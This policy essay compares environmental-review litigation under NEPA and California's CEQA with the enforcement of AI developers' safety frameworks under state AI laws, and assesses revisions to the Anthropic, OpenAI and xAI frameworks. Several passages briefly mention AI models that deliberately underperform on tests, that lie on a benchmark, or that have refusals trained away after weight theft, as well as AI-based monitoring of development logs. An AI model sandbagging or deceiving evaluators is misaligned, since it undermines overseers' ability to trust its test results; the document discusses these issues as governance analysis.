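The Calvert Cliffs ruling affected about 65 pending applications covering 97 reactors. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis, 2019) attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions to the ruling, which can explain at most the last ten months. The halt ended in May 1972, so it must have begun around December 1970, seven months before the ruling.

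Engineering firms and the AEC expected the new reviews to add two years to every project. By 1973, the AEC had reduced the average review for a construction permit to less than ten months. Most construction continued during the reviews. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, the AEC suspended part of the work in only a few cases. It let construction of the Calvert Cliffs plant continue because stopping would have been very expensive and further building would do little environmental harm.

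The AEC had caused part of the backlog by putting off reviews for more than a year after NEPA took effect. Still, the ruling was hard on utilities with nearly finished plants they could not yet run.

### How a weak case can hold up a project

After Calvert Cliffs, a plaintiff only had to prove that the agency had left something important out of its study, not that the project was harmful. Judges usually defer to an agency's scientific judgment about an effect it has examined, but Bennon and Wilson note that courts have been much less forgiving when the agency didn't examine an effect or alternative at all. An opponent can always think of another effect or alternative, such as a slightly different route for a highway or the effect of its traffic on a distant town 30 years from now.

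Delay can help opponents even if they lose. Suppose each year of waiting costs the developer of a wind farm $40 million in interest and rising prices. A suit that stops work for 18 months would cost it $60 million, even if the court upholds the agency's review. The developer would gain by offering design changes or payments worth up to $60 million to prevent the suit. An opponent with a poor legal case has nearly as much bargaining power as one with a good case, as long as both can cause the same delay.

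Filing a suit doesn't by itself stop work, however. The plaintiff needs an injunction, and the Supreme Court made these harder to get in 2008 and 2010, when it held that a flawed review is not enough to justify one. Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits and 32 injunctions a year between 2001 and 2013. Even without an injunction, a pending suit can delay a private project because lenders may refuse to fund construction until it is resolved.

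Agencies protect themselves from lawsuits by writing longer reviews, which lawyers call "litigation-proofing". In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages. Since 1978, federal rules had called for no more than 150 pages in normal cases, but final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus appendices averaging 1,042 pages. Some of the extra pages contain useful science, but others are there mainly so that no plaintiff can say the agency forgot something.

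The threat of delay can also change what gets built. In 1972, environmental and community groups won an injunction against the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, after the state had cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979 through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order and continues to supervise. The state agreed to build housing expected to cost $300 million, for a road originally budgeted at $500 million, though the families who lost their homes to the road had a good claim to new ones. The freeway opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion. Inflation explains much of the increase over the original budget, since consumer prices more than tripled between the injunction and the opening.

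Economist Leah Brooks and law professor Zachary Liscow found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a mile of freeway more than tripled between 1956 and 1993. Rising incomes and house prices could statistically explain nearly all of the increase, but richer areas built costlier roads only after 1970. This suggests that wealthier residents had gained new ways to demand tunnels, noise barriers and detours. The study can't show how much of their influence came from lawsuits rather than ordinary politics.

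### How often do people sue, and who wins?

*Understanding NEPA Litigation* examines 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. It comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that wants faster approvals for energy projects. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. Nonprofit groups brought 72 percent of the challenges, and ten organizations brought 35 percent of those. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. Breakthrough concludes that the suits overwhelmingly serve to cause delay.

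The 4.2 years overstates the delay from a typical suit. The count starts when the agency publishes its review, which can be months before anyone sues, and it includes time when work could continue. Cases that reach an appeals court also tend to last longer than those that end earlier. *The Procedural Hangover*, the Breakthrough Institute's expanded study of more than 1,400 trial and appeals court cases, found that the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years.

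Even those figures may be too high. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) points out that Breakthrough's data omit many suits that settled or produced no published decision, and these may have ended sooner. The missing settlements also make the win rate hard to interpret, because an agency that expects to lose has a reason to settle. In the expanded study, courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to correct it in 26 percent of rulings. Agencies therefore won most of the time, but courts found flaws too often for the suits to be considered baseless.

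The rate of lawsuits depends on which decisions are counted. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013, but their total includes the many minor actions that agencies excused from detailed study. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transportation projects whose final impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 100 of them (28 percent) in court, and 89 of those suits included a NEPA claim.

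| Type of project | Number studied | Faced a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind energy | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Power transmission | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Solar projects faced the most suits of any major type, even though they help replace fossil fuels. Large solar farms can destroy desert habitat, and the people who care about that habitat live nearby or visit it, while the benefit to the climate is spread across the world. But the sample contains only 22 solar projects, and many solar farms on private land don't need a NEPA review.

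Bennon and Wilson suggest that review times differ partly because of who funds the project. Private investors in a solar farm lose money while they wait, so they accept the risk of a suit to finish the review sooner. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study for years to avoid a suit. If this is right, the threat of lawsuits slows many projects that are never challenged in court, and a count of court cases misses most of the burden.

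The study also found that projects facing a suit were more likely to be canceled. The suits may not have caused the cancellations, because opponents may be more willing to sue over a project with weak finances or little local support.

### A lawsuit over forest thinning

Breakthrough's best-known example is the Smokey Project, a plan to protect a forest from fire by thinning trees and setting controlled fires on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in northern California. The US Forest Service approved it in 2012. Conservation Congress, an environmental group based in Montana, sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had not properly studied the effect on the northern spotted owl, a threatened species.

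In February 2017, a federal judge agreed that the study was inadequate and stopped the project until the Forest Service corrected the study. The judge lifted the injunction in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. The next year, before most of the work had begun, the August Complex fire burned more than a million acres, including the entire project area.

Breakthrough acknowledges that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire damage. It still claims that the suit probably harmed the owl's habitat more than the Forest Service's work could have. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the injunction lasted only 13 months, the fire started more than two years after it ended, and a fire that large might have burned through thinned forest too.

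Even so, the case shows how a correct ruling can have a bad result. The judge had to decide whether the Forest Service had studied the owl properly, not whether the owl would be safer if the work went ahead.

### California's stricter law

California passed its own Environmental Quality Act in 1970. Since a 1972 court ruling, the law has also covered private projects that need a public permit, so a neighbor can use it to challenge an apartment building. It is more demanding than NEPA. If a project would do significant harm, the agency must adopt feasible ways to reduce that harm. If serious harm would remain, the agency can approve the project only if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm.

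Jennifer Hernandez, a lawyer who represents developers, and her colleagues at the firm Holland & Knight studied suits filed under the law between 2010 and 2012. Plaintiffs most often challenged housing among private projects, transit among public works, and renewable energy among industrial and utility projects. About 80 percent of the suits concerned land in or next to already developed areas, where new homes usually do less damage than on open land. Hernandez later reported that suits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 homes, nearly half of what the state builds in a year.

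That comparison makes the suits look more damaging than the numbers can prove, because many challenged homes eventually get built. A 2016 study by the consulting firm BAE Urban Economics for the Rose Foundation, an environmental charity, reached a much milder conclusion, estimating that opponents sued over 0.7 percent of the projects that underwent review between 2013 and 2015. Like the one-in-450 figure for NEPA, this rate counts a small project the same as a huge one.

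Moira O'Neill, Giulia Gualco-Nelson and Eric Biber studied housing approvals in five Bay Area cities and found that the cities also caused delay by choosing to review housing projects case by case, even when the projects followed the zoning rules. State law requires environmental review only when officials have discretion over a project, so the cities could have avoided many reviews by approving these projects automatically.

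Some plaintiffs have used the law against measures that most environmentalists support. In 2006, a San Francisco judge blocked the city's plan for new bicycle lanes because officials had not studied its effects, such as heavier car traffic on narrowed streets. The city wrote a report of more than a thousand pages, and the judge did not fully lift the injunction until 2010. In 2023, an appeals court faulted the University of California, Berkeley for failing to study how noisy the residents of a proposed student housing project would be. The legislature changed the law that year, and the state's supreme court let the project proceed in 2024.

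A law that lets anyone enforce a public duty also lets companies use it to protect their sales. When the city of Manhattan Beach banned plastic bags, a coalition of bag makers and distributors sued to demand a full study of the harm from paper bags. California's supreme court ruled for the city in 2011 but held that the coalition had standing to sue.

In June 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws exempting most new housing within cities from the California Environmental Quality Act. Private groups can still sue to enforce the act, but they can no longer use it to challenge these projects, which had been one of their most frequent targets.

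### What the suits have achieved

NEPA suits have exposed serious flaws in agencies' environmental reviews. The Army Corps of Engineers approved the Dakota Access oil pipeline's route under a reservoir that supplies water to the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe without writing a full impact statement. Experts pointed out that the pipeline's leak-detection system couldn't detect leaks smaller than 1 percent of the pipeline's flow, or about 6,000 barrels a day at the time. The tribe sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the Corps had not adequately answered this and other criticisms and had to write the full statement. The court let the oil keep flowing in the meantime.

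Adelman and Glicksman, whose work Bennon and Wilson summarize, studied NEPA suits from 2001 to 2015. Environmental groups filed most of the cases and won substantially more often than other plaintiffs. Adelman and Glicksman argue that groups suing merely to cause delay would have won less often. The groups' win rate is evidence against the idea that most of the suits were frivolous, but a group can have a sound legal argument and still want delay more than a better review.

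The Environmental Law Institute examined 325 NEPA cases from the early 2000s and found that outcomes also depended heavily on which party's president had appointed the judge. Adelman and Glicksman found that plaintiffs in trial courts were twice as likely to win against the George W. Bush administration as against the Obama administration. The Bush administration's reviews may have been worse, but the Institute's finding suggests that some plaintiffs won or lost because of the judge rather than the quality of the review.

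Some of the benefits never appear in court records. In the late 1960s, nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, and utilities resisted paying for cooling towers. The NRC's history reports that many gave in when they realized that lawsuits, delays and public anger would cost them more than the towers. By 1971, most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included cooling systems. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore lead a company to reduce a real harm, just as it can lead an agency to pad its reports. Nobody has measured which happens more often.

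Lawsuits are also only one reason that projects take so long. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research group Resources for the Future, cites evidence that renewable energy projects get through NEPA review faster than the average project and that much of their development time falls outside the review. Shortening reviews could even lead to more lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their impact statements faced fewer suits, perhaps because they did better work or because they wrote the statements to hold up in court.

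### The Supreme Court tells judges to defer

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the railway after an environmental review that ran to more than 3,600 pages. A lower court set aside the approval, partly because the Board had not fully studied the effects of extra drilling in Utah and of refining the oil hundreds of miles away.

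On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by a vote of 8 to 0. It told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and how much detail it contains, as long as the agencies' choices are reasonable and explained. An agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, even if it can foresee those effects. A flaw in the review also doesn't necessarily justify canceling the approval. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway because of what others might do with the oil.

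The Court blamed intrusive judges for making "litigation-averse agencies" spend ever more time on reviews, in a passage quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. It responded by making it less risky for an agency to leave something out of a review. This should mean that fewer good projects are wrongly blocked, but it also makes it easier for an agency to ignore the harm from a bad project it wants to approve. The AEC's narrow rules of 1970 illustrate this risk, because the agency was supposed to promote the industry whose plants it reviewed.

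Agencies have done well in court since then. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined 44 rulings that applied the decision and found that agencies won more than 80 percent, close to their earlier success rate on appeal. The recent appeals suggest a larger change. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, count 32 federal appeals decisions in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright. Agencies won 12 of the 13 that came after *Seven County*, according to Danko (2026), so they had won only 10 of the 19 before it. They then won every appeal in 2026 up to the time of Danko's talk.

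Courts still find violations. WilmerHale describes an Alaska case in which the Forest Service defined a project's purpose so narrowly that it had effectively chosen the outcome before comparing alternatives. A judge in Washington State threw out another Forest Service review because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. But judges now often tell an agency to fix its study while the project goes ahead. Lower courts canceled only three agency actions between the ruling and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026), though environmental groups were still filing suits.

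It is too early to say whether the ruling has led to more or faster construction. Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, reports that the ruling's effects are largely untested because businesses have been cautious. The White House also withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules in 2025 and told agencies to write their own (Kranz and Perls, 2025), so the ruling's effect will be hard to separate from that of the new rules.

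### Private suits over AI safety frameworks

State AI laws, like NEPA, mostly regulate procedure. The main difference is that under the AI laws, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer violates its safety framework.

NEPA's history suggests that this restriction may not be enough to stop private groups from suing. Congress created no right to sue over environmental studies, but an older general law let people sue anyway. California's Unfair Competition Law could allow similar suits over SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws expressly ban private suits, which makes such suits harder to bring there.

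If private groups could sue AI developers, they would have a reason to search the developers' frameworks for gaps, as they do with environmental impact statements. A plaintiff could argue that a developer had left out an important danger under any of SB 53's ten required topics. Developers might respond by adding description, perhaps hundreds of pages of it, but unlike agencies they could also weaken their own commitments, so the longer framework could contain fewer promises than before.

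Suits against AI developers could also be more common than the low overall rate for NEPA suggests. Most NEPA decisions concern minor actions that nobody wants to fight over. Only a few companies train frontier models, and nearly every major release attracts attention. The 28 percent rate for large infrastructure projects is probably a better guide, although those projects affect particular places, so local people have an obvious reason to sue.

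The effect of a suit would depend heavily on whether the plaintiff could get an injunction. Without one, the company could release the model and would probably replace it before the case ended, since the median case in Breakthrough's larger study took 19 months. If the court did grant an injunction, even a few weeks of delay could lose the company customers, and a group with a weak case could demand a settlement, much as it could from a wind farm developer.

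*Seven County* would offer AI companies little protection, because the ruling requires judges to defer to public agencies, and no agency approves a frontier model under the state laws. NEPA also requires an agency to publish its study, but many of a developer's test results are confidential, so a plaintiff might have to sue just to find out whether the company ran the tests it promised.

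## Can enforcement block changes that would make AI safer?

A judge can apply the law correctly and still delay something useful, as the dispute over thinning trees in the Mendocino National Forest showed. Enforcing AI safety promises could also delay useful changes, in three ways. A promise may name a test or danger threshold that newer research has made outdated. A court order may require a company to keep a practice after it has found a better one. Or a company may keep a poor rule because it expects to be sued over any change.

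Anthropic ran into outdated promises within a year of publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version listed placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. By 2024, the company had switched to tasks it considered a stronger test of the same ability. Anthropic later listed the switch among its departures from the letter of the policy, because a reader could take the old text to require an amendment first. The policy also required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from danger. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that safety margin, and it said its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. A fine for these departures would have punished the company for using a better test and for failing to do something its researchers didn't know how to do.

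But most promises only set a minimum. Anthropic could have run the placeholder tasks alongside the better ones with some extra staff time. An old promise makes models less safe mainly when it takes people or computing power away from better work, or when it forbids something that safety now requires. For example, a company that had promised a month of testing before every update couldn't quickly release a fix for a dangerous flaw.

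Fear of lawsuits is harder to observe, as with the nuclear plants that never applied for digital controls. Suppose a better test would save a company $1 million, but switching carries a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $30 million. The expected legal cost is $1.5 million, so the company keeps the old test, even if the new one would protect the public far better. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, after California's SB 53 took effect, but the revisions carried little legal risk because the policy is voluntary and the company answers to California under a separate document.

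### The rules for changing a safety framework

SB 53 makes it easy for large developers to change their safety frameworks. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", and it doesn't require advance notice, state approval, or evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one.

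A company could therefore adopt a weaker rule on March 1, release a model under it on March 2, and tell the public on March 31. The company's required report on the new model might reveal the change sooner, because it must summarize the company's risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. A prosecutor could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

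The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text contain the same 30-day rule. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, so it might ask developers to send it their changes early. From 2028, Illinois auditors will check whether companies followed the rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws have created a de facto national standard, so the freedom to amend is effectively national too.

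A developer can usually weaken a promise lawfully just before it takes effect. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, before any of these laws existed. Its third-level security standard had required the company to stop all thieves except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a legally required framework if the company published the change with a justification. If the change wasn't material, the company wouldn't have had to publish either.

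The laws do set some limits on amendments. Nothing in them lets an amendment erase a past breach. Their ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the justifications developers give for amendments. The framework must explain how the developer updates it, so a developer that skips its own amendment procedure breaks the framework. For example, OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to present material updates to the safety committee of the foundation that controls the company.

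Consumer law can also limit how a company changes its promises. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The Commission treated the retroactive change as unfair. A customer who signed a long contract because of a safety promise might make a similar argument, but usually no customer has signed a contract because of a promise about future models.

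Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accept stricter terms. They must record how and why they changed a framework, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The update doesn't need the Office's approval. But the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", so a company that weakens it too far breaks the Code even if it fully explains the change. The Code's preamble also says that a more efficient method should count as an advance if a company can demonstrate that the method is at least as safe. This gives European officials a reason to accept a better test, while the American statutes provide no such reason.

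Developers have further reduced their legal exposure by keeping two sets of promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the document that SB 53 enforces. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the older framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. The new framework does not explicitly require those safeguards for models with high cyber capabilities, so the same accusation would now be much harder to bring under SB 53.

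### Changing a court order

A consent decree is a court order, so a company must persuade the judge to change it and can't simply post a new version on its website. If the company departs from the decree, it risks punishment for contempt of court.

The Supreme Court set the main federal test for revising a consent decree in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Inmates had sued over conditions in Boston's old jail, and a 1979 decree provided for a new one with single cells. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The Court held that a party seeking to revise a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the revision is suitably tailored to that change. A judge may allow a revision if compliance has become much more burdensome, unforeseen obstacles have made the decree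 unworkable, or enforcing it would harm the public interest.

A developer stuck with an obsolete test could argue that using it harms the public. But the Court added that a party ordinarily can't rely on events it actually anticipated when it agreed to the decree. Every AI company knows that its tests will become outdated, so a judge could refuse to help one that promised a particular test, unless the decree provided for replacements.

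*Horne v. Flores* (2009) concerned an order about how Arizona taught English learners. The order followed a trial rather than a settlement, but the same rule on changing orders applied. The lower courts had focused on whether the state had increased its funding enough. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they should have asked whether Arizona was now obeying the underlying law by other means. Applied to AI, this approach would let a company change how it provides a promised protection. But the Court was also concerned about federal judges controlling state budgets, and a private company can't claim deference on that ground.

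Both cases moved slowly. The Boston sheriff waited about two and a half years just to learn which test applied. The Arizona lawsuit began in 1992, and a judge lifted the order in 2013. Most of the current AI suits are in state courts, which follow their own rules. California judges may modify an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if modifying it would serve "the ends of justice", which gives them more discretion than *Rufo* gives federal judges.

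Many orders have lasted far longer than an AI company could plan for. In 2018, the Justice Department counted nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments still in force, most of them with no end date, and began asking courts to terminate the ones that no longer served competition. The Paramount decrees, which separated Hollywood studios from their theaters after a 1948 ruling, lasted until 2020, when multiplexes and streaming had already transformed the business. Newer orders usually expire, but federal antitrust decrees now typically last about ten years, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection orders usually last 20.

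A court order can still serve its purpose decades after a judge issues it. In *Brown Fades* (2012), Sean Reardon and colleagues studied more than 200 school districts that courts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. They found that segregation gradually increased after the release, compared with districts still under orders.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered four dangers: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI was to grade each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every grade with safeguards was medium or lower.

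The April 2025 version no longer required testing for persuasion. It also dropped the low and medium grades, and allowed OpenAI to release a "high" model if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI would no longer routinely test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities, and reserved those tests mainly for models whose weights it planned to release.

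The revision added reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and research into newer problems such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI said it could handle persuasion better through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. It also wanted clearer thresholds and automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

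Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had left the change on fine-tuned models out of its list of revisions. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports criticism that OpenAI also "quietly" dropped manipulation. This criticism is less fair, because OpenAI announced and explained the removal of persuasion.

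An enforcer of the old text could have made OpenAI continue to test for persuasion, which would have taken little effort and produced useful evidence. But forbidding the release of any model still graded high for persuasion might have been a mistake, because a model that explains medicine or law more clearly will probably also be more persuasive. The enforcer could also easily have mistaken the new grade labels for a weaker rule, although both versions required OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards had reduced the risk from a dangerous ability to an acceptable level.

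The enforcer's strongest case would have been against ending tests of fine-tuned models. Anyone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals to help with an attack, so a test of the unmodified model can miss the danger. OpenAI could also have kept testing fine-tuned models while adopting the rest of the revision.

The EU Code later brought back one of the dropped subjects, harmful manipulation, by listing it among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes it, but without restoring the earlier test. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no danger levels for manipulation, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

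### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic went further in the February 2026 version of its policy. It dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if protections fell behind its models, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It also moved the most demanding protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

In return, Anthropic added regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes those goals as targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. For the threshold at which AI dramatically accelerates research, it promised ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its development work. It would use AI to search those logs for threats and suspicious behavior. It also promised to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that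 other relevant developers are doing so.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The second was that it couldn't yet specify which future tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough.

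Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered a further reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher for the Midas Project, quotes this account but argues instead that companies will keep discarding inconvenient promises because no law stops them. The article also criticizes the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them.

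*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. An enforcer could have answered that Anthropic itself said the situation it feared hadn't arisen. The rewrite also reversed the default. Anthropic would previously pause unless its rivals' conduct gave it a reason not to, but now it follows the stricter recommendations only if its rivals do.

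The old text would have mattered most in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The old text had a similar threshold, worded differently, which required at least enough security to protect a model's weights from state-level attackers. An enforcer could have demanded proof of that security, and a pause if Anthropic didn't provide it.

Insisting on the security would have been easier to defend than insisting on the pause. A stolen model is dangerous whatever other companies promise, unless the thief could take an equally capable one from a less careful rival. The pause would have been a mistake if competitors had moved ahead with weaker protections, but right if it had given Anthropic time to secure its models or had persuaded other companies or governments to slow down too. Nobody can show which would have happened, so the claim that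 enforcement would have been wrong is plausible but unproven.

Anthropic could also have published risk reports and a roadmap while keeping its commitment to pause, so the rewrite's new features shouldn't be credited to dropping that commitment. The best reason to think the two were connected is Karnofsky's argument that a company may assess its models more honestly when the results can't stop its work. But METR found that Anthropic's August risk report, published months after the company dropped the commitment, still understated how much AI had accelerated its research.

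### Would a halt also stop safer models?

The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco ask the court to bar five developers from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had when the suit began, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also ask it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable models.

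Such an order would block a replacement that was both safer and more capable, even if the extra ability had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. A company could still retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, or release a smaller and safer one, as long as the result was no more capable. It could also keep using AI to study how to control existing models.

Safety and capability are hard to separate. A model that is better at noticing when a user is trying to trick it is safer, but it also understands people better. If the court counted an improvement on any test as greater capability, the order could prevent many safety fixes. If it used an average of many tests, a developer could comply while making a model much better at hacking and slightly worse at everything else. The court would have to choose a measure, and researchers don't agree on one.

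The starting point is also unclear. If a developer's "most capable systems" include models it has built but not released, the order might let the company release a dangerous one while forbidding it to train a safer successor. If the limit applies to each company separately, a developer that was behind in November could never build a model as capable as those its rivals already sell.

The blocked replacements might be the beneficial changes that count most in the error-cost formula, because they would protect against catastrophe. The plaintiffs can reply that new models add dangers faster than they add protection, in which case the halt would still do more good than harm. The court could limit the mistake by allowing a replacement that independent tests found safer and no more able to help with the gravest harms. The judge would then depend on the kind of technical evidence that courts find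 hardest to assess.

### Telling an improvement from a retreat

No single fact proves that a company is weakening a promise for the wrong reasons. An enforcer can look at several signs together.

| What to check | Suggests an improvement | Suggests a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The new safeguard is working before the old one ends | The old safeguard ends while the new one is only a plan |
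| Timing | The company proposes the change before it knows a model's results | The change follows a failed test or a missed deadline |
| Precision | Outsiders can tell whether the company keeps the new promise | Only the company can tell |
| Fit with the reason | The change goes no further than the stated problem requires | The reason covers only part of what the company dropped |
| Disclosure | The company marks every change in the text | Readers discover some of the changes themselves |

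Anthropic's 2024 autonomy test passes the check on replacement because the company had already run this better test when it dropped the old one. Its 2026 security projects do worse on the check because researching strong security does not put it in place.

xAI's treatment of a failed test looks much more like a retreat. In August 2025, the company said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent, as Gallagher recounts, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The exception may have had some technical basis, but xAI hadn't written it into the rule before the model failed.

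Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to meet it, which is a useful standard. In April 2026, after launching new security and safety research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. An honest revision should look like this, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

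Disclosure is the easiest sign to check. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions, but its version history lists none for the 2026 rewrite, so an outsider had to compare two long documents to find out which promises were gone. The missing comparison isn't evidence of concealment, because a complete rewrite is hard to mark up.

The timing of a rule change can make it look more or less justified than it is. Companies often reread their rules shortly before a release, so they will find real defects then as well as inconvenient requirements. When the dispute is about a test, an enforcer can ask the company to run the old and new versions on the same models for a few months. The company has good evidence for the change if the new test catches dangers that the old one missed, but must justify it further if the new test only passes more models.

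## Which enforcement designs reduce error and capture?

To compare two safety tests fairly, an enforcer needs people who understand both tests and gain nothing by favoring either. A legislature can write the law so that the enforcer is more likely to have such people, but most designs reduce one kind of failure and worsen another.

| Design | Failure it targets | Failure it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
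| Expert panels and specialist courts | Misreading technical evidence | Capture, because a few people decide every case |
| Independent audits | Missed breaches | False reassurance, if the developer picks the auditor |
| Notice and time to fix a breach | Wrongful enforcement | Missed breaches, because the first offense is free |
| Fines in place of injunctions | Blocked improvements | Harmful changes that earn more than the fine |
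| Cost-benefit test for new demands | Ratcheting | Neglect of dangers that are hard to measure |
| Expiry dates | Outdated orders | Protections that lapse unnoticed |
| Several enforcers | Capture | Wrongful enforcement |
| Limits on moving to industry | Capture | Lack of expertise, because fewer specialists take the job |
| Private suits | Inaction by officials | Obstruction |

### Expert panels, specialist courts and audits

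An expert panel can tell an official whether a safety test measures what the company claims it measures. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have such panels advise the Commerce Department on which organizations may check developers' safety work. Judges rarely appoint their own experts, so a permanent panel would help more often than court-appointed experts do. But its members would probably come from the small group of people who test AI models, many of whom have worked with the developers.

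A specialist court is riskier. In 1910, Congress created the five-judge Commerce Court to review federal decisions about railroads. Critics thought the court favored the railroads, and Congress abolished it in 1913. Earlier that year, the Senate had removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for using his position to get favorable business deals from railroads with cases before the court. A railroad would have found it much harder to win over the dozens of ordinary federal judges who might hear its cases. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, since specialist judges read patents no more accurately than generalists did.

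An audit helps the enforcer find out what a company did. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an auditor every year, as the law firm Akerman explains. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

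OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but several trade groups opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association said the state had no standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. It wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

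These objections matter most when an auditor must judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and much less when the auditor is checking whether a company ran a promised test.

The Illinois law also lets the developer choose its auditor. It forbids the two to have a financial interest in each other, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

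An experiment in India tested what happens when companies can't choose their auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

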